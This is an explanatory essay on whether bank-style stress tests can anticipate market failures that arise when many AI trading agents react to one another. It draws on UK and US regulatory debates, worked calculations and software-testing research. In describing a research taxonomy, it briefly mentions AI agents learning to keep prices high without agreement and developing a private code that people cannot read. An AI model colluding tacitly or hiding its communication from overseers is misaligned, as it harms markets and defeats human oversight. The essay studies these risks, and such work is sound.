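# Can Scenario-Based Stress Tests Anticipate Failures That Arise from Interaction Among AI Systems?

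## What a stress test is and what an interaction failure is

In a stress test, a firm or an authority works out how that firm, or a whole system, would fare under a severe scenario. The scenario is a series of events that the testers fix before they begin, such as a three-year fall in house prices or the loss of a payment service for two days. Engineers do something similar when they load bridges and aircraft wings, but the term is used mainly in banking. Bank supervisors use the results to judge whether a bank has enough capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

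Regulators are now considering how to apply stress testing to artificial intelligence. Financial firms have begun to hand decisions to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with little human involvement, and many of these agents may come to react to the same news and to one another's trades. Critics argue that stress testing misses the failures these agents could produce together, because no single agent would cause them. Defenders answer that testers can extend the method, or that nobody should have treated it as a forecast.

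### The standard test

A bank stress test begins with a scenario that gives figures for national income, unemployment, house prices, interest rates and share prices, usually for several years ahead. Each bank, or the supervisor on its behalf, then estimates how many of its borrowers would default under those conditions, how much its securities would lose and how much income it would still earn. The net loss comes off the bank's capital, and the supervisor compares what remains with a minimum. Finally, the authority adds up the losses of all the banks and judges whether the system could keep lending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) presents the 2025 test of British banks in this way, with policymakers' judgements in the main text and each bank's results in an annex.

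In the basic version of the test, house prices affect the banks, but the banks do not affect house prices. This is a fair simplification for a single bank of modest size, since its own sales and refusals to lend hardly affect the economy. It becomes doubtful when the banks are collectively large and respond in the same way.

### Failures that no participant causes

An interaction failure occurs when a system fails because of how its parts respond to one another, even though each part passes its own test. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop, in which the parts' reactions change the conditions they are reacting to.

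London's Millennium Bridge showed such a loop on its opening day in June 2000, when the deck began to sway sideways under the crowd. People shifted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the deck further and made more people shift their steps. The structure was strong enough for the load, and no walker did anything unusual. In later controlled trials with groups of walkers, engineers found that the sway stayed small up to a certain number of people and grew fast just beyond it.

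When many systems fail at once, the cause is not necessarily an interaction failure. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 software update as a patch that itself caused disruption. The computers failed together because they had all received the same faulty update. Testing it on one machine of the affected type could have revealed the fault.

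In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, asked MPs to imagine AI trading that goes very well. Traders with a good model make money, others adopt similar models or stop trading, and the market grows efficient and uniform until a shock arrives. He compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after the Asian crisis and Russia's default. In his telling, a move away from fair value ruined the fund because its positions were far too large, not because its model had become wrong. He saw the same pattern on a small scale in flash crashes, sudden falls in which traders react to something unexpected and "they all get out at the same time". He said these have not been systemic, but one could imagine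 the same thing on a much larger scale. Herding here means many participants taking the same action at once, though getting out may be prudent for any one of them.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a test can miss this. Suppose bad news lowers the price of an asset by s per cent. N agents trade the asset, and each reacts to every 1 per cent fall with sales that lower the price by a further f per cent. The value of f depends on how much an agent sells when the price drops and on price impact, which is how far a sale of a given size moves the price. All percentages are of the starting price.

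The first fall is s. The agents' sales then take off another s × Nf. They react to that second fall as well, which takes off s × (Nf)², and so on:

total fall = s + s(Nf) + s(Nf)² + … = s/(1 − Nf), as long as Nf is below 1.

If Nf is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. A real price cannot drop below zero, and buyers or a trading halt might well step in earlier. "No limit" means only that nothing inside the loop stops the fall. With s = 5 and f = 0.002 the results are these:

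| Agents (N) | Nf | Fall in a fixed-scenario test | First three rounds of the loop | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 5% | 5, 0.01, 0.00002 | 5.01% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5% | 5, 1, 0.2 | 6.25% |
| 400 | 0.8 | 5% | 5, 4, 3.2 | 25% |
| 500 | 1 | 5% | 5, 5, 5 | no limit |

If a tester applies a fixed 5 per cent fall to each firm, the loss per firm is the same in every row. If each firm holds £100 million of the asset, each loses £5 million, whether it has 99 competitors or 499. Adding up the losses does not help much, because the total rises by only a quarter, from £2 billion for 400 firms to £2.5 billion for 500, while the market goes from a bad fall to a collapse. Putting one agent into the market by itself and letting it react to its own sales would not help either, because the agent passes the test when its sales add only a hundredth of a percentage point to the fall.

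A good reply to this is to run the test again. The testers collect the sales that firms say they would make after the first 5 per cent, work out the new price, give it to the firms and repeat. With 400 agents the running total goes 5, 9, 12.2, 14.76, and by the tenth round it has reached 22.3 on its way to 25. With 500 agents the price falls another 5 points every round, with no sign of slowing. On this view the fixed-scenario test merely stops too early. Breeden points out that the Bank already has experience of stress simulations with several rounds, its system-wide exploratory scenarios, in which market participants learn of each other's actions.

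But the repeated test gives the right answer only if the testers know f, and they need to know it very precisely close to the threshold, where the falls are largest. With 100 agents, a 10 per cent error in f hardly matters, because the total fall still comes out between 6.1 and 6.4 per cent. With 400 agents, the same error gives a fall of about 18 per cent if f is too low and about 42 per cent if it is too high. If f is really 0.0025 and not 0.002, the fall has no limit.

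Hall described an error of this type from before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had packaged mortgages into securities that received high ratings because the mortgages seemed unlikely to default together. The correlation between defaults then went from very low to very high. Hall told the Treasury Committee that those who lost the most had mispriced this correlation and had not seen how sensitive they were to it.

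The example also treats all agents as identical, but real traders differ. When agents differ, the total fall depends on the sum of their individual values of f, and an agent that buys when prices fall has a negative f. If 100 of the 500 agents buy as forcefully as the others sell, the sum drops from 1 to 0.6 and the total fall is 12.5 per cent. A market of varied traders can therefore absorb a shock that would collapse a market of the same number of identical ones. This is why regulators worry more about agents sharing a handful of AI models than about the number of agents. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the case of traders who rely on a small group of models with overlapping training data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

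### Four meanings of "anticipate"

Anticipating an interaction failure can mean predicting what kind of failure will occur, under what conditions, how large it will be, or when it will happen. People who disagree about whether stress tests can anticipate these failures often mean different things by the word.

Anticipating the kind of failure means knowing that it can happen, which in the example means knowing that selling can feed on itself. This requires only writing down the loop, not measuring anything, and it is enough to justify having a plan or a circuit breaker (a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far or too fast). Anticipating the conditions means knowing what causes the failure. In the example, the cause is Nf coming close to 1, through more agents, more similar agents or a thinner market. A supervisor who knows this can monitor those conditions and perhaps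 limit them. Anticipating the size means knowing whether it will be 6.25 or 25 per cent, and a bank's capital requirement depends on this. The timing can't be calculated from the formula. Someone who knew f exactly would still not know when the bad news will come, or in which year the number of agents will grow from 400 to 500.

A stress test can get the size of a fall right even if nobody foresaw the interaction that causes it. A supervisor who tests banks against a 25 per cent fall because of a possible recession has chosen the right size for the market of 400 agents, but may never have thought of the selling loop.

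### The dispute in Britain

The public argument has gone furthest in the United Kingdom. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which oversees the finance ministry and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. It recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, run AI-specific stress tests to build firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks.

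The Bank answered on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the "wait and see" label and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, particularly while the future path of AI is so uncertain. She then described three pieces of work. The Bank was analysing a range of economic and market outcomes that AI investment and adoption might bring, so that its stress tests, including the system-wide ones, would cover them. It was working AI scenarios into tests of cyber defences and operations. And "separately" it was developing simulations with other central banks, to learn under what conditions AI agents that trade might herd and make a market stress worse. (Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements, is the main one.)

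Breeden neither promised a stress test of AI trading nor gave a date for one. Her letter includes AI in the scenarios mostly as a source of shocks and leaves the question of how agents react to one another to simulations. The stated aim of those simulations is to find conditions, not to estimate size or timing. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reported that the FCA and the Treasury also rejected the Committee's description, arguing that existing rules already apply to AI. The Treasury's position was that firms must already manage the risks of the technology they use, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

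Much of the defence of scenario tests rests on their purpose. At the October 2025 hearing, the MP Chris Coghlan suggested to Hall that watching these risks would not stop a crash. Hall told the Treasury Committee that his scenarios were to some extent thought experiments. He said they help the authorities see what to look at and worry about, and leave them better prepared than if they had merely called the matter complicated. This is a modest claim that scenarios can anticipate the kind of failure.

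Hall also argued that British households, companies and banks are fairly resilient to shocks. The Financial Policy Committee tries to ensure that a shock does not do the damage of 2008. This argument has merit because a bank that can survive a 25 per cent fall can survive it whether a recession or a crowd of agents causes it, so the tester may not need to understand the loop. But someone still has to choose the size of the fall, and in a market of 500 agents no figure would be severe enough. Hall thought the system-wide test could use an AI-driven scenario in future, once the authorities are "able to think of a scenario".

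Critics start from the fact that supervision mostly proceeds firm by firm. David Geale of the FCA told the same Treasury Committee hearing that his supervisors do not examine individual models. They expect each firm to know what outcome it intends, test for it and show evidence. The FCA's testing schemes likewise take in particular firms with particular products. Hall's own testimony shows the limit of this approach. He distinguished an AI model with a hidden flaw, which its managers can look for and guard against with off switches, from a market in which one kind of good model has become dominant. In that market there is no flaw to find, and the risk depends on how diverse the models are across the whole market, which he called hard to monitor.

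The Financial Policy Committee has since taken a similar view. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Committee's November assessment that widespread autonomous systems could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving less time to respond, even if each system works as its owners intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and the interactions among several.

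The critics calculate correctly that a test of one agent will show only 5.01 per cent. But this is an objection only to testing agents one at a time, which a scenario test run in rounds does not do. Even a single-agent test is useful, because it can measure how much one agent sells when the price drops, which is one of the two parts of f. It is still disputed whether anyone can learn f before the agents are trading in large numbers, and whether f will stay the same afterwards.

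On the first point, there is little to measure yet. According to Business Quarter, a survey by the Bank and the FCA found that 80 per cent of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that people control, 46 per cent had agents that act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. On the second, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) note in their research survey, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, that systems which keep learning change their behaviour over time, which complicates the usual methods of checking a model. A value of f from this year's agents may therefore be wrong for next year's.

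The tests now under way or planned deal mostly with dangers other than interaction failures. The Bank's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario with the most capable AI models, but Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes it as a test of how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. The Bank's current exercise on private markets includes a fall in the value of AI companies, so AI appears in it as an asset rather than as a trader that reacts. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next system-wide exercise, but the Bank had not yet decided.

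## How many scenarios there are and how few can be run

The selling loop in the worked example starts from a single shock and has identical agents, so a tester could run every version of it in an afternoon. Real agents differ in what they own and in what they are doing when a shock arrives, so the number of possible scenarios grows very fast with the number of agents. Critics of scenario testing argue that because nobody can list all the scenarios, the harmful one may well be missing.

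### Counting the states

Suppose each agent can be in one of k states. Two agents then have k × k joint states, and n agents have kⁿ. If the states are buying, holding and selling, 20 agents have 3²⁰ joint states, or about 3.5 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take about 110 years.

The order and timing of actions add to the number of scenarios. If 20 agents each sell once, one after another, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. The order matters because early sellers get a better price than late ones, who may be short of cash by the time they sell. The gaps between sales matter too, since buyers may step in if they have an hour but not if they have a second.

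The counting argument is sound against trying every scenario, but it is a strong objection to testing only where similar scenarios can end very differently. Engineers don't need to try every load on a bridge, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39, so one test covers all the lighter loads. Software is often less predictable, since a program can fail on one input and work on the inputs either side of it. In the worked example, small changes matter this much only near the market's threshold. Going from 1 agent to 100 hardly changes the fall, while going from 400 to 500 turns a 25 per cent fall into one with no limit.

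### What a run of clean tests proves

A tester who can't run every scenario can run a random sample. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean trials that a system with failure rate p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

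(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion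 miles and about 500 years. Reported crashes are far more common than deaths, at 190 per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers would take only 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which the fleet could drive in a month.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered having testers fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, they calculated that finding the last fault testers needed to remove would alone take about 340,000 years.

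Butler and Finelli found that testers can check a system to the same standard in 16 days if it receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They set this exception aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, but it may apply to a simulated market that runs a month of trading in moments. The shortage of time would then matter less than whether the simulation resembles the real market.

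Others have objected that engineers already know something about a system before they test it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, makes a related objection to Kalra and Paddock. It argues that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

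How confident engineers are before testing can make a large difference to how confident they are afterwards. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that a design is free of a certain fault, and that the fault, if present, causes a failure in 1 trial in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials they can be about 99.4 per cent sure. However, they had most of that confidence before the trials, so it needs other evidence to support it. Car makers can test brakes and sensors separately, and they have long experience of how cars crash. Supervisors have no comparable experience of markets full of AI agents.

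### Agents that share a model

The 3/p rule assumes independent trials, and agents that share an AI model can break this assumption. Suppose a tester puts 150 scenarios to 20 agents that run on one model and always respond alike, and sees no failures. The 3,000 responses amount to only 150 independent trials. These rule out failure rates above 2 per cent, whereas 3,000 independent trials would be enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

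Sharing a model also makes agents fail together more often. If each of 20 agents panic-sells in 1 scenario out of 100, independently of the others, all 20 do so in 1 scenario out of 10⁴⁰. If they share a model and see the same news, all 20 do so in 1 scenario out of 100.

Separate development does not guarantee independence either. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote, hoping they will not make the same mistake at once. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 0.07 per cent of the time, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together about a thousand times as often as they would by chance, yet engineers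 could test for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure.

But a shared model also makes testing easier. If twenty agents each have 3 possible states and always act alike, they have 3 joint states instead of 3.5 billion. Running a few hundred scenarios on one agent would probably reveal a panic that occurs in 1% of cases. Critics therefore can't claim both that the agents have billions of joint states and that they always act alike. The hard case is agents that act differently on ordinary days and alike on rare ones. Tests on ordinary days would show reassuringly varied behavior, much as mortgage defaults seemed unrelated before 2008.

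### When it does not matter which agent is which

In the total of 3.5 billion, "agent 1 sells and agent 2 buys" and "agent 2 sells and agent 1 buys" are counted separately. If the agents are interchangeable, the market price depends only on how many are buying, holding and selling. The number of ways to divide n agents among k states is (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!), which for 20 agents and three states is 22 × 21 / 2 = 231. A tester could run all of them in four hours at one a minute. For 500 agents the count is 125,751, compared with a 239-digit number using the original method.

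Agents that differ in size, or in who owes money to whom, are not fully interchangeable, but they may fall into groups whose members are. Twenty agents in four such groups of five have 21 × 21 × 21 × 21 = 194,481 joint states. That is too many to run in an exercise with real firms, but a computer can easily run them all.

The order of events also adds fewer scenarios than it seems to if the agents follow fixed rules, because the starting state then determines the later steps and the tester does not have to choose them. Agents that act partly at random need repeated runs from each starting state, which raises the count, but it stays far below the number of possible orders. The argument that there are too many scenarios to run therefore fails for a market of similar agents with known rules. It still has force when the agents differ in ways that matter and nobody knows which differences those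 are.

### Testing combinations of a few factors

Software testers have another answer, which works even when the factors are all different. They do not test every complete state, but make sure that every combination of a few factors occurs in at least one test. A covering array is a table of tests that does this. The one below covers every pair of settings for three switches:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
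|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so four tests find any fault triggered by the settings of just two switches. Complete testing would take eight. The reduction grows with the number of factors. A tutorial from the Austrian research centre SBA Research (2019) gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten switches, which have 1,024 possible states. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) considered a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible states, and estimated that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

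This is useful only if real faults involve few conditions, so Kuhn and colleagues checked how many were involved in past faults. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Of 109 faults in recalled medical devices, 97 per cent would have shown up in a test of all pairs of settings, and the most complex needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures. No failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than six.

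The US standards agency NIST, where Kuhn works, calls this regularity the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but it warns that the method does not guarantee this. However, only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical study had records detailed enough to count the conditions. The figures therefore omit faults that investigators could not reconstruct, some of which may have been complicated.

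Testers can also use the idea to check scenarios they wrote by hand. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of all t-way combinations that a set of tests includes. This is one measure of coverage, the share of relevant situations that the tests have tried. Ten on-off factors have 180 possible pairs of settings, and each scenario contains 45 of them. A supervisor could thus find the pairs that no scenario includes yet, such as a payment outage during a fall in share prices.

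### Does the rule hold for agents that respond?

The interaction rule probably does not hold if each agent counts as a factor. In the worked example, a market of 500 agents collapses, but any six of them alone add only about 0.06 percentage points to a 5 per cent fall. The collapse needs hundreds of agents. A covering array would also tend to miss this kind of failure. With 20 agents and three states each, a few hundred tests could cover every combination of states for any four agents, but only about a third of the agents would be selling in a typical test. If the states were assigned at random, 15 or more agents would sell together in about 1 test out of 6,000.

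The rule is more plausible for conditions that describe the whole market, such as how many agents there are, how similar they are, how strongly they react to a fall and how thin trading is. The worked example has few such conditions, and a covering array of them would include the dangerous combination if the tester had chosen high enough values. But an array combines only the conditions that people think to include. Algorithms that search for bad outcomes can explore many more values than an array, but people must still decide which conditions the algorithms may vary.

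Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. They cite the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose software locked up after a complex series of events. Trading agents depend on sequences because each reacts to what the others have just done. If the agents also keep learning, the tester would have to repeat the whole array from time to time. The software record gives some reason to expect that a few market-wide conditions explain most interaction failures, but it contains no direct evidence about AI agents.

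### Scenarios built by hand

A tester needs to know the right factors before using any of these methods, so someone has to work out what might go wrong among interacting agents. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) tried to do this in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, written for the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems. They collected risks from earlier research, built two detailed cases of their own and sorted the results into a taxonomy.

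They began with a diagram language they call Agentology. One type of diagram shows who interacts with whom. It has separate symbols for humans, software that always responds the same way, and software whose response involves chance. It also has different lines for passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through a shared environment. A second type shows the order of events, with dashed arrows where a later event affects an earlier process. They draw systems this way because they assume that similar structures produce similar risks.

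Darius and colleagues classified the structures using Fromm's scheme, which sorts systems by their feedback. Some systems, like a mechanical watch, have no feedback from the whole to its parts. Others have one feedback loop, which is stable if some reactions amplify a change and others dampen it, and usually unstable if all of them push the same way. More complex systems have many loops. Darius and colleagues concluded that the risks of interacting AI come mainly from unstable loops and from systems with many loops.

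Their first case is an electricity network in which AI agents run homes, trade power and balance the grid. In one part, trading agents treat a favourable forecast for renewable energy as a signal to buy. The price rises, other agents follow the trend, the trade press reports the rise and still more agents buy, until the bubble bursts. A forecast of plentiful wind would normally make electricity cheaper, so the opening step is odd, but the loop would work as well with another signal. The case also covers agents that learn to keep prices high without any agreement, and agents that develop a private code people can't read.

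The second case concerns welfare benefits. An agency's AI agent gives a claimant a high risk score, other agencies' agents treat the score as fact, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The claimant faces more checks, which produce more apparent evidence of risk. Darius and colleagues modelled the case partly on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that could pass its risk reports to other agencies. They knew of no welfare system that yet uses interacting AI agents, and they do not claim the outcome is inevitable.

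Work of this kind can show that a failure is possible in principle by setting out a chain of steps in which no agent has to malfunction. It can also give testers the factors they need for a simulation or a covering array. In the welfare case, for example, a tester would want to vary how many agencies share a score and whether they can see how it arose. Such work anticipates the kind of failure and some of its conditions. Darius and colleagues similarly say that the structure of their diagrams indicates what form of effect to expect but does not predict the effect itself.

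The authors had numbered 13 risks by the end of the electricity case, but nobody knows how many there are in total, so we can't calculate what share the list covers. The list also doesn't give the likelihood of each risk. The welfare case goes through six stages, from the first score to a general loss of trust in the state. If each stage had an even chance of following from the one before, a first score would lead to the last stage only about 3 per cent of the time, even though each added detail makes the story more convincing.

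A diagram also has no numbers for how many agents of each type there are or how strongly they react, and sometimes the conclusion depends on these numbers. In the worked example, a mix of buyers and sellers made the market safer. Darius and colleagues argue that a mix of agents can make an energy market more chaotic, because some agents follow trends, some bet against them and some send false signals to exploit the others. Either outcome is possible, depending on the number of each type and the strength of their reactions.

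## How participants change their behaviour once a test is known

Suppose a supervisor estimates the missing numbers from how heavily firms sold in past market falls, when they were not yet facing the test. Once test results affect how much capital a firm must hold, the firm has a reason to trade differently, and the supervisor's estimate may be wrong from the first day it is used.

### The Lucas critique

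Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The modellers estimated from past data how people spend, invest and set prices, and assumed that these relations would hold under any policy. Lucas objected that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes these relations.

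One of his examples concerns inflation. In past data, output tended to be higher when prices rose faster, and many models implied that a government could keep output high by accepting permanent inflation. Lucas described sellers who see the price of their own product but can't tell whether it has risen because demand for that product is strong or because all prices are rising. They respond as if a fraction θ of any surprise were specific to their product:

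output above trend = θβ × (actual price level − expected price level)

Here β measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another, and θ is the share of unexpected price variation that is specific to single products. If specific and general variation are equal, θ is 1/2. If a new policy makes the general variation three times as large, θ drops to 1/4, and the same surprise raises output by only half as much as before. If the government makes inflation high but steady, sellers come to expect it, so there is no surprise and no extra output. An economist with data from before the policy change would have seen a stable relation and no warning that it would shift.

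Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over a few quarters, but he argued that good forecasts under one policy are no evidence about the effects of another.

The same objection applies to f in the worked example, because agents may consider the rules when deciding how much to sell in a falling market. A test that ties capital to losses on an asset may lead them to sell it sooner or to own less of it beforehand.

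### A portfolio that fits the scenario

Suppose a firm divides £100 equally between two assets, A and B. The supervisor announces a scenario in which A loses 10 per cent and B loses 2 per cent, and the firm can move its money before the test:

| Portfolio | Loss in the announced scenario | Loss if A falls 2% and B falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| £50 in A, £50 in B | £6 | £6 |
| £100 in B | £2 | £10 |

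Moving everything into B cuts the test loss by £4, or two-thirds, and raises the loss from the opposite shock by £4. If every firm does this, they all end up holding the same asset.

The selling loop makes this worse. Suppose 400 firms each hold half their money in B, and each responds to a 1 per cent fall in B by selling enough to lower its price by another 0.001 per cent. Nf is then 0.4, and a 5 per cent fall grows to 8.3 per cent. If the firms double their holdings of B and their sales double too, Nf rises to 0.8 and the same 5 per cent fall grows to 25 per cent. The market for B is now far more fragile, even though every firm's test result has improved.

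The supervisor can respond by running both scenarios and counting the larger loss. With a share w of its money in A, the firm loses 2 + 8w in one scenario and 10 − 8w in the other, so it does best by dividing its money equally between A and B. Choosing one of the two scenarios at random is less effective because the average loss is then £6 for any portfolio. The firm no longer gains by moving into B, but it does not gain by spreading its money either. With thousands of assets, no supervisor can match every scenario with its opposite.

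### Evidence from American banks

Banks can fit their portfolios to a test only if they can predict it. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the published results of four rounds of American tests between 2009 and 2014. For the eighteen banks that took part in all four, projected losses by type of loan had a correlation of 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014.

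These figures exaggerate the predictability somewhat, because a large bank loses more dollars than a small one every year. For losses as a percentage of loans, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.74, or 0.84 and 0.90 without one extreme value for Goldman Sachs. The trading losses of six large banks were also highly predictable, even though trading portfolios change much faster than loans.

Glasserman and Tangirala also compared the two stress scenarios used in 2014. Each scenario had 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have differed in many ways. Yet across the 30 banks tested, a straight-line fit between a bank's loss rates in the two scenarios explained 96 per cent of the variation on average. Bank of America's projected losses, for example, were a little over a quarter higher in the harsher scenario across all types of loan. The milder scenario was in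 effect a scaled-down version of the harsher one and added little coverage.

Banks that kept the same loans would also have had similar results each year, so none of this proves that banks gamed the tests. Glasserman and Tangirala warned that a predictable test could lead banks to optimise for it and create new risks that are harder to detect, but they did not measure whether this happened.

A bank that responds to a stress test by moving from asset A to asset B becomes safer if A really is the riskier asset, so the move is not necessarily gaming. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) studies gaming in theory, and an earlier draft (2020) defines it as passing the test without reducing risk. The draft cites Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) and Cortés and colleagues (2020) as evidence that stress tests affect how much banks lend and how they divide their lending between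 safe and risky loans. Whether such a shift makes the system safer depends on whether the loans that look safe in the test are safe in a crisis, and on how many banks move into the same ones.

The increase in banks' capital is the clearest sign of a real improvement. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the capital ratios of the tested banks have more than doubled since 2009, and their capital has grown by over $1 trillion. Regulators introduced other capital requirements in the same period, so the increase can't all be due to the tests.

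### Whether to keep the model secret

Supervisors could try to prevent gaming by hiding the model that estimates losses in a scenario. Leitner and Williams analyse this choice with one bank and one regulator. The bank can buy a safe asset, which always passes the test, or a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate. The bank always wants the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset would be worth enough in a crisis.

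To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the bank gains 1 if it buys the risky asset and passes, and loses 1 if it buys the asset and fails. Without knowing the regulator's estimate, it buys only if its chance of passing is above one half. If a good asset passes 45 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent, the bank buys neither, and society loses a useful investment. If the regulator makes the test easier, so that the chances rise to 60 and 40 per cent, the bank buys the good asset and still avoids the bad one. But if the regulator reveals its estimate before the bank chooses, the bank buys the bad asset whenever it is going to pass, which is 40 per cent of the time.

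In Leitner and Williams' model, full secrecy is better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely. Partial disclosure can be better still, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk. The regulator might reveal only whether its estimate is above or below some level, so that a low estimate discourages the bank. Full disclosure can be better than secrecy if banks differ greatly but must all meet the same pass mark.

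The model has only one bank, so it can't show a failure that arises from interaction between banks. But Leitner and Williams note that publishing how the Federal Reserve's models treat hypothetical loan portfolios could make banks' holdings more alike. A regulator that cares about this has a reason for secrecy beyond those in the model.

One argument for disclosure is that the regulator's model may be wrong. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that little is known about how accurate these models are, and that outsiders can't check them because they are confidential. Banks also complain that they can fail the tests despite their best efforts to prepare. The Federal Reserve's proposal adds that banks can plan better, and may lend more, if they understand their future requirements.

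### The Federal Reserve chooses disclosure

Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve for more openness. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models in full and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important model changes. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had taken a lawsuit and criticised the old system for its limited transparency, volatile results and lack of a meaningful appeals process. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, called disclosure critical to the Federal Reserve's compliance with the law on how agencies make rules.

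Michael Barr voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, tidy their balance sheets for the test, and buy temporary hedges they could not maintain in a real crisis. He also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk analysis, and feared that the assets the models favour would build up across the system, like the move into B but on a national scale.

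Barr pointed out that the American test leaves out contagion between large banks that are under stress at the same time, and that cautious assumptions elsewhere help make up for this. He calculated that the proposed changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in 2024 or 2025 by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He also complained that the Federal Reserve accepts in its proposal that gaming will increase but does not estimate by how much, though his own statement gives no estimate either.

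Some design choices could limit gaming. In the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), staff recommended moving the date of the balance sheets used in the test from 31 December to 30 September. If draft scenarios come out in October, as they did in 2025, banks could not then adjust those balance sheets to that year's scenario. They could still adjust them to the models, which stay public all year.

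The draft scenarios for the 2026 test were published for comment before the test took place. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had already decided to keep capital requirements unchanged until 2027, so banks had less to gain from a good result, and Barr had described the draft scenario as mild by past standards.

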